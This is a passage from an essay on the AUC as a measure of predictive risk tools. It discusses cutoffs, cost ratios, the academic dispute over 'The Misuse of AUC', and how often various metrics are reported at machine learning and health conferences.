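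In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, Baker, Bosch and colleagues correctly report that Rice and Harris's article recommends no cutoff. But they wrongly accuse Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues of claiming that it does. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues said only that Mathematica had cited Rice and Harris for a cutoff.

Other authors label similar values differently. HireVue, which sells hiring software, wrote in 2021 that a model with an AUC above 0.60 can separate two classes "fairly well". In a 2022 review, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in larger independent studies of sentencing tools and called the tools' performance poor to moderate. By Desmarais and Singh's labels, the same range is fair to excellent. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues found similar conflicts among government reports on risk tools.

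The label also depends on which measure a researcher picks. Desmarais and Singh reviewed 53 American studies and labelled performance on several measures, using scales meant to be equivalent. The AUCs ranged from fair to excellent, but the odds ratios suggested poor performance for most of the tools. COMPAS ranged from poor to good across the measures, and was good on the AUC, which most of its studies reported. Such conflicts can arise because the correlation depends on how common violence is. In the calculations above, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a correlation of 0.35 ("good") when half of the people are violent, but 0.16 (only "fair") when 5% are.

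In the same year as the review with Desmarais, Singh warned in his own article that benchmarks for the AUC vary considerably and were never meant for predictive models. He gave the example of Static-99, a tool for sexual offenders that rates men with six or more points as high risk. If the only man who reoffended had scored five points and everyone else had scored fewer, the AUC would be a perfect 1, even though the tool rated nobody as high risk.

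### Legal duties and political choices

The law does not seem to explain why the AUC remains the standard. The First Step Act calls for annual "statistical validation" of the federal prison tool but doesn't specify a statistic. It also requires the Justice Department to put every prisoner in one of four risk categories and to compare reoffending among prisoners in the same category, looking for unwarranted disparities, but the AUC doesn't help with either task. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare a system's accuracy and the measures used, but doesn't prescribe a measure. When a law requires validation without defining it, an agency can comply by using whatever measure is customary. This probably helps keep the AUC in use, although I know of no agency that has given this as its reason.

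Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest a more troubling explanation, that the AUC hides choices policymakers should make behind "the veil of mathematical rigor". As evidence, they point out that people who debate cutoffs take for granted a model that the agency has already picked by its AUC. Outside criminal justice, they found that Los Angeles County used the AUC both to choose a model that helps staff respond to reports of child neglect and to compare the model's performance by race. Some counties have since changed the cutoffs on tools of this kind.

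This evidence shows that using the AUC leaves open the political choice of how to weigh the two kinds of error, but not that anyone adopted the AUC for that reason. Developers may have a good motive for leaving out the costs, since it isn't their place to decide how many harmless people a county should detain to prevent one assault. Leaving that decision to officials does no harm if they make it openly. Public officials are able to make it, as Philadelphia's probation leaders did when researchers pressed them to name a cost ratio.

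Singh's discussion of the number needed to detain suggests another way moral disagreement favours the AUC. Some people would accept detaining five people unnecessarily to prevent violence by a sixth, and others would not. Singh calls this "a moral rather than a statistical matter" and says it makes standard guidelines for the number hard to write. Guidelines for the AUC are much easier to agree on, because people who would never agree on a cost ratio can all calculate the same AUC. A measure that shows the trade-off between the two errors is therefore less likely to become a profession's standard, even if nobody is trying to hide the trade-off.

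Developers also have an interest in favourable results. They conducted the research for 22 of the 72 samples in Desmarais and Singh's review, including all of the research on several tools. A developer might prefer to report that a tool is "good" rather than that most of its flags are wrong. But independent researchers rely on the AUC too, so self-interest can't explain most of its popularity.

### The dispute over *The Misuse of AUC*

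Baker and colleagues, who mostly study prediction in education, wrote their article to reply to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. Both groups have a stake in the matter. Baker and colleagues have used the AUC in many papers, and two of them have worked on large commercial prediction projects. Three of the five authors they criticise work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned against PATTERN.

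Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make three main criticisms of the AUC: it is an unreliable guide to how often a tool is right, it hides the choice of cutoff and the costs behind that choice, and it can't show whether a tool is calibrated or fair. Baker and colleagues agree that these problems are serious but deny that the AUC causes them. They say that any measure is misleading when people use it alone, and that the share of correct predictions also ignores calibration and differences between groups.

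This reply works for some of the charges. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues mention a Wisconsin system that accurately predicted which pupils would drop out but had no effect on graduation. Baker and colleagues rightly answer that no measure of prediction can make an intervention work. The reply is weaker on costs and calibration, where some alternatives don't share the AUC's faults. Net benefit and expected loss are also single numbers, but calculating them requires stating a cost ratio. The Brier score takes calibration into account, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

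Baker and colleagues object most strongly that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues fault the AUC for failing to track the share of correct predictions, a measure with well-known faults of its own. They warn that replacing the AUC with this measure could make matters worse for the people whom agencies score. The warning is fair when the predicted event is rare.

Despite this objection, the criticism of the AUC still holds because it doesn't depend on equal costs. In one of Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' examples, a model with an AUC of 0.88 must make two false positives to catch all five people who have the event, while a model with an AUC of 0.84 makes only one. If each model uses its best cutoff, the one with the lower AUC has the lower loss whenever k is above 0.5.

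The two groups also argue about the word "accuracy". Mathematica's report said that its models identified pupils at risk with "a moderate-to-high level of accuracy" and defined accuracy in a footnote as the AUC. Baker and colleagues defend this as ordinary language for a general audience. They add that the same researchers considered nine measures in a more technical report. But a school official is more likely to read the general report, and could easily take "accuracy" to mean the share of pupils the model classifies correctly.

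Both sides make mistakes about statistical reliability. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues are right that an AUC is less certain when few people have the event, but the error rates they infer from PATTERN's AUC are far too low. The share of correct predictions is an ordinary proportion, so its margin of error has a simple formula, contrary to what Baker and colleagues say. If a tool is right about 80% of 1,000 people, the margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way. Baker and colleagues also say that AUCs from different datasets can be compared safely. The base rate doesn't prevent such comparisons, but differences between the people do, as PATTERN's results for different groups show.

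Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues say that the AUC measures how clearly a model produces one good decision point. Baker and colleagues object that they have never seen this definition and that the AUC's critics cite no source for it. They describe the AUC as a measure of performance at every possible cutoff, with all cutoffs counting equally. Their description is more accurate but still imprecise. The AUC averages the true positive rate evenly over false positive rates, which is not the same as weighting all cutoffs equally or, as Hand showed, weighting all cost ratios equally.

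The reply's best argument for the AUC is that cutoffs change. A model that does well at only one cutoff may do badly after an agency moves the cutoff or the population changes. Some agencies have several responses with different costs, and some developers try to make a model fairer by setting separate cutoffs for different groups. A model that ranks people well over a range of cutoffs helps in all these cases. The Justice Department has moved PATTERN's cutoffs several times, so the concern is realistic.

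It is an argument for looking at a range of cutoffs, though, whereas the AUC covers all of them. Baker and colleagues point out that if a school would offer help to about 5% of pupils, a model's performance when it flags 90% is probably irrelevant. They suggest using the partial AUC instead in such cases, but the bounded Brier score is a better choice because it limits the cost ratio rather than the false positive rate. The bounded score still gives one number for ranking models, which Baker and colleagues consider essential for choosing among them.

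*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* defends the AUC more carefully, by distinguishing between comparing methods in general and evaluating a model for a particular use. In a general comparison, a researcher has no reason to value correcting one wrongly ordered pair over another, so it makes sense to use the AUC, which treats them equally. When misses are much worse than false positives, the paper recommends giving priority to mistakes among people with low scores. The argument about general comparisons is a good reason to report an AUC for a new algorithm that nobody has yet decided how to use. A county that validates a pretrial tool on its own defendants is in a different position, because it knows what happens to the people it flags.

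In practice the two groups hold similar positions. Baker and colleagues reject a universal pass mark, oppose relying on any single measure and compare the AUC to broccoli, which is healthy but not a complete diet. They say their opponents apparently want to abolish it, but Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues write that using the AUC "is not inherently bad" and that the right measures "may or may not include AUC". The two groups still disagree, mostly about which measure should come first when an agency chooses a tool, and Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues have the better case there.

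### Machine learning and medicine

The AUC is less dominant in machine learning than its critics sometimes suggest. Flores and colleagues used a language model to examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, then checked the results with a stronger model and read a few papers themselves. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported the share of correct predictions. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health, only 33.6% of such papers did, while 78.8% reported the AUC.

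This pattern fits the historical explanation. The AUC is most popular in health research, where it arrived through radiology, and in violence risk assessment, where psychiatrists and psychologists introduced it. Researchers in general machine learning also lack agreed cost ratios, yet most use a measure that sets k at 1, so unknown costs alone can't explain why researchers in a field settle on the AUC. Flores and colleagues found that fewer than 15% of papers used measures such as the Brier score, so measures that average over cost ratios aren't widely used in any of these fields.

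Some researchers recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against the true positive rate, as an alternative to the AUC for rare events. At the health conference, 27.7% of papers reported this measure. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* disputes the common belief that it is generally better than the AUC when events are rare. A computer-aided search of over 1.5 million papers found that authors often repeat this belief without a citation or credit it to papers that don't support it, much as Mathematica credited its pass mark to Rice and Harris.

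Correcting a ranking mistake raises the precision-recall area most when it involves the people with the highest scores. This can suit an agency that flags very few people, but it tends to favour groups with higher base rates. The paper simulates two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly picks the best of several random changes to the ranking. Choosing the changes by AUC improves the ranking in both groups, while choosing them by precision-recall area improves it in the group with the higher base rate and worsens it in the other. In criminal justice, where heavier policing can raise one group's recorded base rate, a tool chosen by precision-recall area might rank people in less policed groups badly.

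Medicine has gone furthest in adopting a measure that includes costs, since its reporting guidelines recommend decision curves. Yet in the survey by Flores and colleagues, every measure other than the AUC, the share of correct predictions and the precision-recall area appeared in fewer than a quarter of the papers at the health conference. That conference is for machine learning researchers, and clinical journals may differ. Still, a recommendation alone does not seem to quickly change what researchers report, even in a field that has the formula, the software and many published examples.
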